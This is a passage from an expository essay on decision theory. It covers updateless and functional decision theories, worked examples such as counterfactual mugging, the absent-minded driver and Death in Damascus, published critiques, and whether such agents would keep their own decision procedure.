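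Suppose Alice is holding a low card. If she updates on this, she shows the card, because showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she reasons this way, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Hiding a low card costs Alice 25 cents in her actual situation, but a policy of hiding it would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

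The advantage of choosing a policy in advance depends on Bob's ability to predict how Alice plays. If he always said 50% about a hidden card, whatever her habits, she could show low cards and hide high ones at an expected loss of 12.5 cents, and she would choose the same policy if she updated on her card.

### When updating finds the best policy

To see exactly when the two methods agree, group the histories by what the agent observes in them. The value of a policy becomes

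EU(π) = Σ P(x | π) × E(U | x, π)

with one term for each observation x. P(x | π) is the probability of observing x under policy π, and E(U | x, π) is the expected utility in the cases where the agent observes x.

If the policy has no effect on how likely each observation is, and the payoff after observing x depends only on the action taken there, the policy's expected utility simplifies to Σ P(x) × E(U | x, π(x)), and the agent can choose the best action for each observation separately. Within each term, P(x) multiplies the value of every action by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. An agent that updates on x discards all the other terms and divides the remaining one by P(x), and neither step changes which action is best.

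In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) argues that worlds a decision cannot affect only add a constant to total utility. Ignoring these worlds serves the same purpose as Bayesian updating in other theories.

Dai illustrates this with an urn holding five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours so far and states a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white.

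Consider what the agent should say after one red ball. Its answer matters only in the half of all possible orders that begin with red. In 4/9 of these the second ball is red too, so the answer contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

to the expected score. This is largest at q = 4/9, the share of red balls left in the urn, which is also what a Bayesian would say after updating. The Bayesian calculation simply leaves out the factor of 1/2.

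Predictors and copies can break the simpler formula in two places. The first is P(x), the chance of making an observation at all, which they can make depend on the agent's policy. The hitchhiker in the desert reaches the city with probability 0.99 if its policy is to pay and 0.01 if its policy is not to pay, so an agent that considers only what happens in the city misses most of its policy's effect.

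They can also make the payoff after one observation depend on the action for another. In counterfactual mugging, the policy doesn't affect the coin's odds, but the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. If Omega gave everyone $10,000 on heads, this dependence would disappear. Judged by the prior, refusing would then be worth $5,000 and paying $4,950, so an updateless agent would refuse too. In the card game, Alice's loss with a high card depends on what she would have done with a low one. Two copies that see different things face the same difficulty whenever the payoff depends on both their moves.

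### Dai's two versions

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, did not rank complete policies. For an input x it gave each possible output a the value

EU(x, a) = Σ M(x, a, h) × U(h)

where M(x, a, h) is the probability that h would come about if the agent returned a on input x. The agent returns the output with the highest value. It still doesn't update, because it does not rule out the histories in which it receives some other input.

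This is enough to handle counterfactual mugging. Dai writes the problem as a short program that runs once for each result of the coin, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. In one run, Omega asks the agent for $100. In the other, Omega uses a subroutine to predict the agent's answer, and the agent receives $10,000 if Omega predicts that it would pay. The agent gives each run a weight of one half and considers how its output would affect both.

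Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that choosing to pay raises by d the probability that Omega predicts payment. On average, the agent gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d and loses 0.5 × $100, so it should pay if d is greater than 1%.

In 2010 Dai found a problem that this version could not reliably solve. Omega copies the agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

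Copy 1 has to work out what its own output implies about copy 2. If it assumes copy 2 will make the same choice, both options seem worth nothing. If it assumes copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both seem worth $10, so it might as well pick A. But copy 2 runs the same program and can reason the same way, so it picks A too, and neither gets anything.

UDT 1.1 compares complete policies instead:

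| Output for number 1 | Output for number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose the policy in the second row, copy 1 looks up its entry and finds A, and copy 2 finds B.

UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there are no ties. In an example on LessWrong, somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. UDT 1.0 may choose $10, depending on its prior. Suppose it treats the simulated answer as independent of its own and assigns probability q to that answer being $10. Asking for $10 is then worth $10 × q, and asking for $20 is worth $20 × (1 − q). If q is above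 2/3, it asks for $10 on both sides of the coin, which confirms its expectation. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and asks for $20 on both sides, because that policy pays the most.

The formula for UDT 1.0 does not specify M, so these failures are not inevitable. An agent would pass both tests if its M linked each output to the right output for the other input. But whoever supplied such an M would already have had to work out how the copies should coordinate. In UDT 1.1, the agent works this out itself.

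### The absent-minded driver

In all these cases the agent can tell its situations apart. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) studies agents that cannot always do this. Its best-known example is a driver going home from a pub on a road with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

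The driver makes the same observation at both exits, so his policy has only one entry. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. McAllister's notation covers this policy if one treats the probability of continuing as the agent's output.

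Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver will want to change his plan on the road. Take the simple plan of always continuing, which is worth 1. It takes him past both exits, so when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (2016) gives the value of leaving at that point as

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2

Leaving now looks twice as good as keeping to the plan, although the driver has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit, he must conclude that this is the first exit. He should therefore continue, and the argument starts again.

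In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reject this conclusion. They accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when driving, but deny that this produces a paradox or inconsistency.

The best plan, p = 2/3, shows how the two stages can agree. A driver who follows it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times out of three. Of all the occasions on which he finds himself at an exit, 3/5 are therefore at the first and 2/5 at the second. Suppose he considers changing only what he does at this exit, and expects to follow the plan at the other one. His options are worth:

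- leave now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Always continuing fails this test, because leaving now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1.

The conflict comes back if the driver assumes that a change of mind would apply at both exits but still believes there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first. He then calculates that keeping p at 2/3 is worth 1.6 and lowering it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. But the 3/5 figure comes from the old plan. A driver who continues only one time in three reaches the second exit less often, so 3/4 of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. With that figure, the new plan is worth only 1.5. Judged from the pub, it is worth 1, while the old plan is worth 4/3.

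In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to critics, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein explain that they meant to point out faults in the model commonly used for such problems. What a driver at an exit should treat as fixed is a question about that model, and the standard description of the problem doesn't answer it.

An updateless driver never needs a probability for which exit he is at, because he computes 4p − 3p² once, from the point of view he had at the pub. He must evaluate the policy as a whole, because the same entry in it can apply twice on one journey. Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) brought the puzzle to LessWrong about a month after he proposed his theory.

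### The number of policies

Apart from the urn, the examples so far have had at most four policies without randomisation. With k possible observations and two actions, there are 2^k such policies, which means 1,024 for ten observations and more than a billion for thirty. If the sum separates, an agent with thirty possible observations needs to compare only two actions for each, sixty values in all.

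An agent makes many observations over time, and its policy must cover every possible sequence of them. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible sequences. Even an agent that acts only once, choosing between two actions after the tenth observation, has 2^1,024 possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

Dai described the search as exhaustive only to keep the explanation simple, and expected a real agent to use a cleverer method. For the urn, he suggested generating random policies, scoring each one and keeping the best. This avoids listing every policy, but good ones get harder to find by chance as the number of possible histories grows.

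No shortcut for finding the best policy works in every environment. An environment could reward a single policy and punish all the others, and an agent with no further information could find the right one only by trying them all. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous Diffractor (2024) about updateless agents with limited computing power, therefore begins by restricting the kinds of environment the agent might face. If a small change in how the agent acts in one situation shifts the chances of later observations by the same amount whatever the agent does elsewhere, the environment takes far fewer numbers to describe.

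Even then, the best action in one situation can depend on the rest of the policy. One of Diffractor's examples is a game in which an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and nothing if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent will fight. The expected payoff is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

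The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which gives a payoff of 9/16. Whether the agent should fight slightly more often depends on how often it already fights.

Diffractor proposes improving the policy gradually. The agent starts with a guess about how it behaves in general, then works out which action would raise its expected utility under the prior if it took that action slightly more often in its present situation. By repeating this, it can reach a policy that no small change would improve. As the name UDT1.01 suggests, this is closer to Dai's first version than to his second, and it can get stuck in the same way as the first. An agent that initially expects to ask for $10 on both sides of the coin would keep asking for $10, because changing its answer on one side alone would lower its expected utility.

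Demski and Garrabrant point out a further limit, which more computing power would not remove. An agent can choose a policy in advance only if it can foresee every situation it might meet. A real agent has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along, and it cannot use its prior to rank responses to an observation that the prior never included.

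## Treating a decision as the output of a computation

Choosing a policy using the prior makes a difference only if the agent observes something before it acts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, neither player observes anything, so each has only two policies, cooperate or defect. An updateless agent that counts only the causal effects of its policy still defects because it regards the copy's move as fixed, whereas logical decision theories do not.

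### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with pocket calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, barring a fault. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that both systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

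Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her notes depend on the display both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. A shared history could explain why calculators on Earth agree, but humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also build calculators that agreed.

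In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent acts as a second calculator. A gene that causes both a habit and a disease doesn't compute anyone's decision, so the disease does not depend on the decision in this sense. In his 2010 work on timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky argues that the two cases differ. Before the predictor studies it, a CDT agent would accept a device that binds it to take one box, because the device makes a full box more likely. In a world where a lesion causes both cancer and the taste for smoking, the agent would decline a device that binds it to give up smoking, because giving up wouldn't improve its chances of survival.

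### The graph and the formula

A CDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for its physical act. The agent evaluates an act by cutting the arrows into that node, which leaves the prediction unchanged. TDT and functional decision theory (FDT) add a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, and intervene on that node.

If the agent sets this node to "one box" and follows the arrows, its act becomes one-boxing and the probability that box B is full becomes 99%. If it sets the node to "two boxes", that probability becomes 1%. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for an EDT agent. But the FDT agent counts only the correlations that result from the function. If the problem contains copies or simulations of the agent, the graph also has an arrow from the function to each one's act.

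The 2017 paper gives this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph, x is what it has observed and V is utility. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the agent takes. Inside the brackets, it names the variable that stands for this action in the agent's model. The self-reference is harmless, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself without having already computed its output.

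An agent that follows this formula is nearly certain that it will take one box, and so 99% certain that box B is full. It still leaves the other $1,000 because, to evaluate taking both boxes, it imagines its decision function returning "two boxes", and in that situation the predictor would probably have left box B empty. The causal theorist instead imagines the act changing while the prediction stays the same, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

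Schwarz rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that when a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines a possible situation in which her decision function also returns "one box" but the contents of the box are unchanged. On this account, neither side has to separate the agent's act from its reasoning, and they disagree only about whether the prediction should change too.

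### What FDT does with an observation

The formula for CDT contains the agent's observation as a condition:

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT's formula does not condition on the observation x. Because x appears only in the name of the variable, a different observation changes which node the agent intervenes on but not the agent's probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how this works in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The graph now has two function nodes, one for what the agent does on seeing box B full and one for what it does on seeing it empty. The prediction determines which of them controls the act. Suppose the agent sees a full box, and let q be the probability that it would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. Its options are worth:

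- one box on seeing it full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is better for every value of q. The agent can see the million, but it calculates that box B would have a 99% chance of being empty if its function returned "both boxes" on seeing a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares write "OBS = full" in their formula for this problem, but their calculation does not condition on it. If it did, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so the agent would take both boxes. TDT does condition on the observation, which is the main difference between the two theories.

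The formula chooses an action for one observation, as Dai's UDT 1.0 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Dai's game, in which two numbered copies have to choose different letters, is one such problem. The copies run the same function on different inputs, so the graph has a separate node for each number. An agent that intervenes on only one node has to guess what the other returns, and two copies that make the same guess choose the same letter. Intervening on the whole policy solves this because it sets both nodes at once.

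### An opponent who usually matches

The formula also applies when the other party isn't an exact copy. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector against 0 for the other player. The opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time, whichever output the agent's function returns, because its choice depends on the same computation. The options are worth:

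- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

An FDT agent cooperates. If the opponent matches with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. The two are equal at m = 75%, and below that the agent defects.

But the agent needs to know why the choices match. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's function with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with probability p for reasons of its own. Then:

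- cooperate: 2s + (1 − s) × 2p
- defect: s + (1 − s) × (2p + 1)

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so the agent should cooperate if the opponent is more likely than not to be running its function, whatever p is. If the opponent otherwise tosses a fair coin, a matching rate of 80% means that s is 60%, and a rate of 75% means that s is 50%. If the players match 80% of the time only because they grew up in the same town, s is zero and the FDT agent defects. An EDT agent that still regards its own choice as evidence of the opponent's would cooperate at a matching rate of 80% whether the match came from a shared function or a shared upbringing.

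### The argument from Death in Damascus

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so Levinstein and Soares don't rest their case for FDT on it. They use variants of a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man, who values his life at $1,000, can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicts perfectly, and has already written down the city where he expects to find the man. If they are in the same city tomorrow, the man dies.

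A CDT agent that expects to stay concludes that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe. Once it expects to flee, Damascus looks safe. Joyce's solution is to let the agent adjust its beliefs until neither option looks better, which happens when it assigns a 50.05% probability to staying. Each option then seems worth $499.50, although the agent knows that it will die.

In a variant from Ahmed, fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the coin but not how it will land. Buying it gives him an even chance of survival, for an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A CDT agent calculates that at least one city is worth $500 or more without the coin, so it turns down the coin and dies. An FDT agent calculates that Death will be in whichever city its function returns, so both cities are worth nothing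 to it and it buys the coin.

Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might buy the coin. They therefore add a third destination, Mount Olympus, where a man who dies gets to talk to the gods. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. The payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
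| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to Olympus pays less than going to either city, so a causal theorist who holds Death's location fixed must rule it out. But Death always predicts correctly, so the agent will meet Death wherever she goes. Meeting Death pays $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city, so FDT and EDT agents both choose Olympus.

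Levinstein and Soares then use XOR blackmail to distinguish FDT from EDT. An FDT agent that receives the letter about termites reasons that a different output would change the circumstances in which the letter is sent, but not whether the house has termites. It therefore refuses to pay, while an EDT agent pays.

The argument depends on readers agreeing about these cases. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would not accept that CDT gets Ahmed's coin case wrong. He also thinks defenders of EDT would deny that EDT gets any case wrong. The Olympus case does challenge causal theorists, who must recommend a city even though everyone involved knows that going there brings no benefit.

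FDT's advice can also depend heavily on how one draws the graph. Levinstein and Soares discuss an example from Joyce in which a citizen could shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10 to the citizen and a miss −30. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them bold but shaky. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. So two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and the average payoff among shooters is about −17.

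Levinstein and Soares assume that the lesion affects which algorithm a person has. They draw no arrow from the lesion to the output of the decision function, because a fixed function returns the same output for the same inputs whatever happens in somebody's brain. They also assume that each algorithm sometimes departs from FDT's recommendation. When the recommendation does take effect, the chance of having the lesion is only 20%, so shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. They acknowledge that filling in the story differently could change the answer.

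### Spohn's causal route to one box

In a 2012 article, Wolfgang Spohn argued for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without giving up causal decision theory. Ordinary causal models start from the act and leave out what leads to it. Spohn's reflexive models also represent the agent's decision situation, which consists of its beliefs, desires and intentions. In Newcomb's problem, this situation causes both the act and the prediction. An agent that evaluates its decision at this earlier point can count the full box among the effects of deciding to take one box. Spohn applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle and concludes that it can be rational to drink the toxin.

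Like FDT, his approach places the choice above both the act and the prediction. But the arrows are ordinary causal ones, so he doesn't need to say what would happen if a fixed function returned something else. This helps wherever a common cause links the agent and the predictor, but not with the human and alien calculators, which agree without a common cause. Levinstein and Soares call his theory a very non-standard version of CDT, and treat it as the one possible exception to their claim that CDT agents never climb Olympus.

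### Six theories on two axes

A theory can take either the logical step or the updateless step without the other, so there are more combinations than the theories described so far. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sets out these combinations using graphs in which every variable has a second node, its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent does for each observation. An arrow runs from the rule to the act, and in Newcomb's problem the prediction also depends on the rule.

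One way decision theories differ is in whether they are updateful or updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless theory must evaluate rules instead of acts and must also stop conditioning on observations, because an agent that evaluates rules but still conditions on seeing the million will usually choose as it did when it evaluated acts.

The other axis is how the theory connects an option to its results. Evidential theories condition on the option, and causal theories intervene on it. Functional theories also intervene, but in a graph with a wider notion of causation. Suppose two players have identical source code. Intervening on one player's rule could mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on that player's machine, which leaves the other player unaffected, or changing how the code compiles wherever it exists, which changes both players. MacDermott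 and colleagues call a graph "logical-causal" if its interventions work in the second way.

| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Conditions on the act and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | As CDT, in a logical-causal graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
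| **Updateless EDT** | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | Intervenes on the rule, in a logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin. The agent's rule causes the prediction, so intervening on the rule changes what the predictor does. The twin's rule is physically separate, so the same intervention doesn't affect it. This also explains why an agent using Soares and Fallenstein's updateless variant of CDT pays in retro blackmail.

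MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier updateful version of FDT, though they see a similarity to Spohn's theory. TDT, as usually described, also belongs in that category. They group Dai's updateless theory with FDT, although they understand that Dai intended it to be evidential.

The theories also differ in how an agent could learn what it needs to apply them. An agent using EDT could watch similar agents face the problem and record their choices and results. An agent using CDT could assign choices at random, so that no predictor could foresee them. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires knowing what would happen if a function returned a different output, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

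MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only observed correlations between rules and results, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking case. If they are right, an agent could get most of FDT's promised benefits without a theory of logical counterfactuals. But an agent that can work out its own rule gives every other rule a probability of zero, so it cannot condition on following any of them.

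### Which computation is a system running?

FDT tells an agent to consider every system that computes its decision function, so it matters which systems those are. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact of the matter about which function a system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't and omits it when the ordinary one does. If the sign has its usual meaning, this calculator gives the negative of each answer, so it computes a different function. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function in another notation.

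The foreign calculator is physically the same under either reading. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one interprets the predictor's symbols. FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

The calculators are a weak example, because the two displays vary together on either reading. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, the foreign display would change too, since the negative of a sum depends on the sum. Likewise, a predictor could record "one box" with any symbol, and the contents of the box would still depend on the agent's function.

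MacAskill gives a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states, so with enough freedom in choosing the map, a great many processes run a great many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some map, an agent choosing between boxes would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. One could answer that constructing such a map requires already knowing what the algorithm returns, whereas a predictor's model can be used to find out. That would exclude contrived maps, but it wouldn't define computation. Yudkowsky and Soares stay neutral on what computations are and assume that the agent somehow identifies the right dependencies.

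A commenter on MacAskill's post argues that the difficulty isn't unique to FDT, since EDT also runs into trouble if the agent is a program that can prove too much about its own actions. The commenter adds that, in single-player problems, choosing the best policy according to the prior achieves much of what FDT's supporters want without having to deal with logical counterfactuals. That approach helps in problems with transparent boxes but not in problems with a twin, where the verdict depends on whether two machines compute the same thing.

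### Partial copies and simple predictors

Real predictors rarely have an exact model of anyone. Levinstein and Soares say that a decent approximation of an agent should still vary with the agent, and that FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms. They admit that no full theory of such similarity exists.

MacAskill points out that a predictor need not approximate the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, she could just ask people where they come from. Nothing in her method resembles the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent would treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's supporters could accept this result. MacAskill responds that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her prediction.

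The nationality example is less damaging than it looks. If the predictor goes by nationality alone, an English agent that takes one box finds it empty. An EDT agent that knows it is English would also take both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. MacAskill's other examples, such as a predictor who has watched the agent's past behaviour, are harder to dismiss. That behaviour came from the same decision function, or an earlier version of it, and FDT's supporters have no agreed way to say how strong the link is.

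He also argues that FDT makes too much depend on tiny differences. If a simple physical process causes both a tendency to one-box and a full box, FDT treats the case like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If the process then grows more complicated in small steps until it is a predictor who reasons about the agent, FDT must at some step switch to recommending one box, although that step changes almost nothing.

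A switch is not a fault in itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the best choice also switches when s passes one half, but the values of the two options change gradually and are equal at that point. An agent that doesn't know whether a process computes its function can treat s as a probability and get the same smooth change. But MacAskill's agent could know every physical detail of the process, and s would then have to measure the degree to which the process computes the function. Nobody has defined that quantity.

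### How much changes with the output

An FDT agent must also decide how many of the systems running FDT to imagine acting differently, even if everyone agrees on which systems those are. As Schwarz reads the theory, the agent supposes that FDT in general recommends some act, which would change what every FDT agent in history does. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make him miserable. He would rather exist in misery than not exist at all, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable.

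Schwarz also asks whether the agent can hold FDT's advice on other problems fixed while imagining different advice on this one. If it can't, it may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

The formula partly answers both points. It intervenes on the output for one particular set of beliefs, graph and observations. The father surely had different beliefs, so his decision was a different output of the same function, and the son's intervention need not affect it. But most real opponents and predictors also lack the agent's exact beliefs. To keep its reason for cooperating with a near-copy, the agent must include others whose inputs differ slightly from its own, and it then needs a principle that counts the near-copy but excludes the father.

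Schwarz would prefer the simpler supposition that the agent is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. This could be true, so nobody has to imagine a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, and found that it leads back to the same difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses, so the agent must also imagine the predictor making her prediction as though that function had behaved differently.

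## Whether updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure

A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor would pay for a new decision procedure, and so would an EDT agent that expects the XOR blackmailer's letter. Proponents of updateless theories hold that their agents would decline to buy one. Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". The argument for this claim is short, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions.

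### The argument

Take an updateless agent with a fixed prior and fixed utilities, and let π* be the policy with the highest expected utility by that prior. Somebody now offers the agent a different decision procedure at a price c. The offer is one more thing the agent can observe, so every policy already contains an entry for it. If the agent accepted, its behaviour up to that point and everything the new procedure made it do afterwards would add up to some policy π′. The agent already compared π′ with π* when it chose, so for any price above zero

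EU(π′) − c < EU(π*)

The agent therefore never pays for a replacement, and accepts a free one only if the two policies are equally good. It also gains nothing by binding itself to π*, because it will follow π* anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the claim on an agent that has just had bad luck. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She runs it and sends the agent a letter only if she predicts payment, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that an agent will pay. An agent that pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses gets one only by mistake and loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), so the FDT agent refuses.

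Suppose such a mistake happens and the agent receives a letter. It would not switch to CDT for the day, even though it would then pay and save $999,000. It declines for the same reason that it refuses to pay: switching to CDT whenever a letter comes is a policy of paying, which costs $1,000 on average, while refusing costs $900.

### What the argument assumes

The inequality holds only under five conditions:

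1. **The prior stays fixed.** An agent that began to rank policies by its updated beliefs could come to prefer a different one.
2. **The utilities stay fixed.** An agent that expects to want other things later has reason to restrain its later self, whatever its decision theory.
3. **Computation costs nothing.** An agent that has searched only some of its policies should welcome a faster or better search.
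4. **The agent has a correct account of counterfactuals.** It has to know what would follow if it adopted each policy, including policies it will not adopt.
5. **Payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do.** Otherwise π′ could be worth more when a different procedure produces it.

The condition on computation is the least troubling in principle. An agent that adopts a better search method keeps its standard for ranking policies and comes closer to meeting it. But every real agent has a search method that could be improved, so the argument shows at most that a real updateless agent would keep its standard, not that it would keep the program it uses to apply that standard.

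### Fair problems

The condition on payoffs is the same fairness condition that rules out the superintelligence that demands alphabetical order. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) allows payoffs to depend on the agent's single choices or its policy, but not directly on its algorithm.

Suppose a party scans every agent's code and fines it $1,000,000 if it uses FDT. An FDT agent that knew this in advance would rewrite itself to use a different procedure, since it could then behave the same way without being fined. Someone could fine the followers of any other theory in the same way, so no theory is reflectively consistent in every possible problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but think it has no bearing on which decision theory is better.

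Which problems count as fair depends on the theory being tested. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, counts a problem as fair for updateless theories if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation. For timeless decision theory, which updates, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually gets. Counterfactual mugging is therefore fair for updateless theories but not for timeless decision theory, because the $10,000 payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

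One may therefore suspect that each theory passes because the class of fair problems was defined to suit it. A causal theorist could likewise call a problem fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent's act causes. That would exclude Newcomb's problem, and Gibbard and Harper meant something close to this when they complained that the problem rewards irrationality. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that in some situations it is better to be irrational. For instance, a man facing blackmail over an indiscretion would be better off if the blackmailer knew that he would irrationally refuse to pay.

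The suspicion is partly right. Once payoffs depend only on policies, the argument for reflective consistency amounts to little more than the claim that the best policy by a given prior is the best policy by that prior. But the condition is stated without naming any theory, and it includes all the cases in which CDT and EDT agents want to replace themselves: Newcomb's problem, the desert, the twin and both kinds of blackmail letter. A causal theorist who wants to exclude these needs a reason for an agent not to care about the effects of being predictable. Even the narrow causal class would not fully rescue CDT, since Eve regrets her rule in the apple puzzle, where nobody predicts anything.

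A harder problem is that nobody has stated the fairness condition exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the player's act, so the game is fair by the simple definition. Yet an FDT agent always loses, while agents with other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent playing against a copy of a CDT agent, but they do not know how to convert problems this way in general.

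They also exclude a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. An updateless agent doesn't need this exclusion, because its policy covers both situations and it can weigh them together. A policy of taking both boxes costs it $979,000 on average if it meets Newcomb's predictor and earns it $1,000,000 if it meets the mind reader. If it is sure to meet exactly one of them, it should adopt that policy when the chance of meeting the mind reader is above about 49.5%. Its existing decision procedure would already choose this policy, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself.

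### A stable agent that still pays

A decision theory can be reflectively consistent without being good, as the updateless variant of CDT shows. An agent using this variant chooses a whole policy by its prior and never departs from that policy. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a CDT agent would turn itself into essentially this kind of agent to stop its standard from changing over time.

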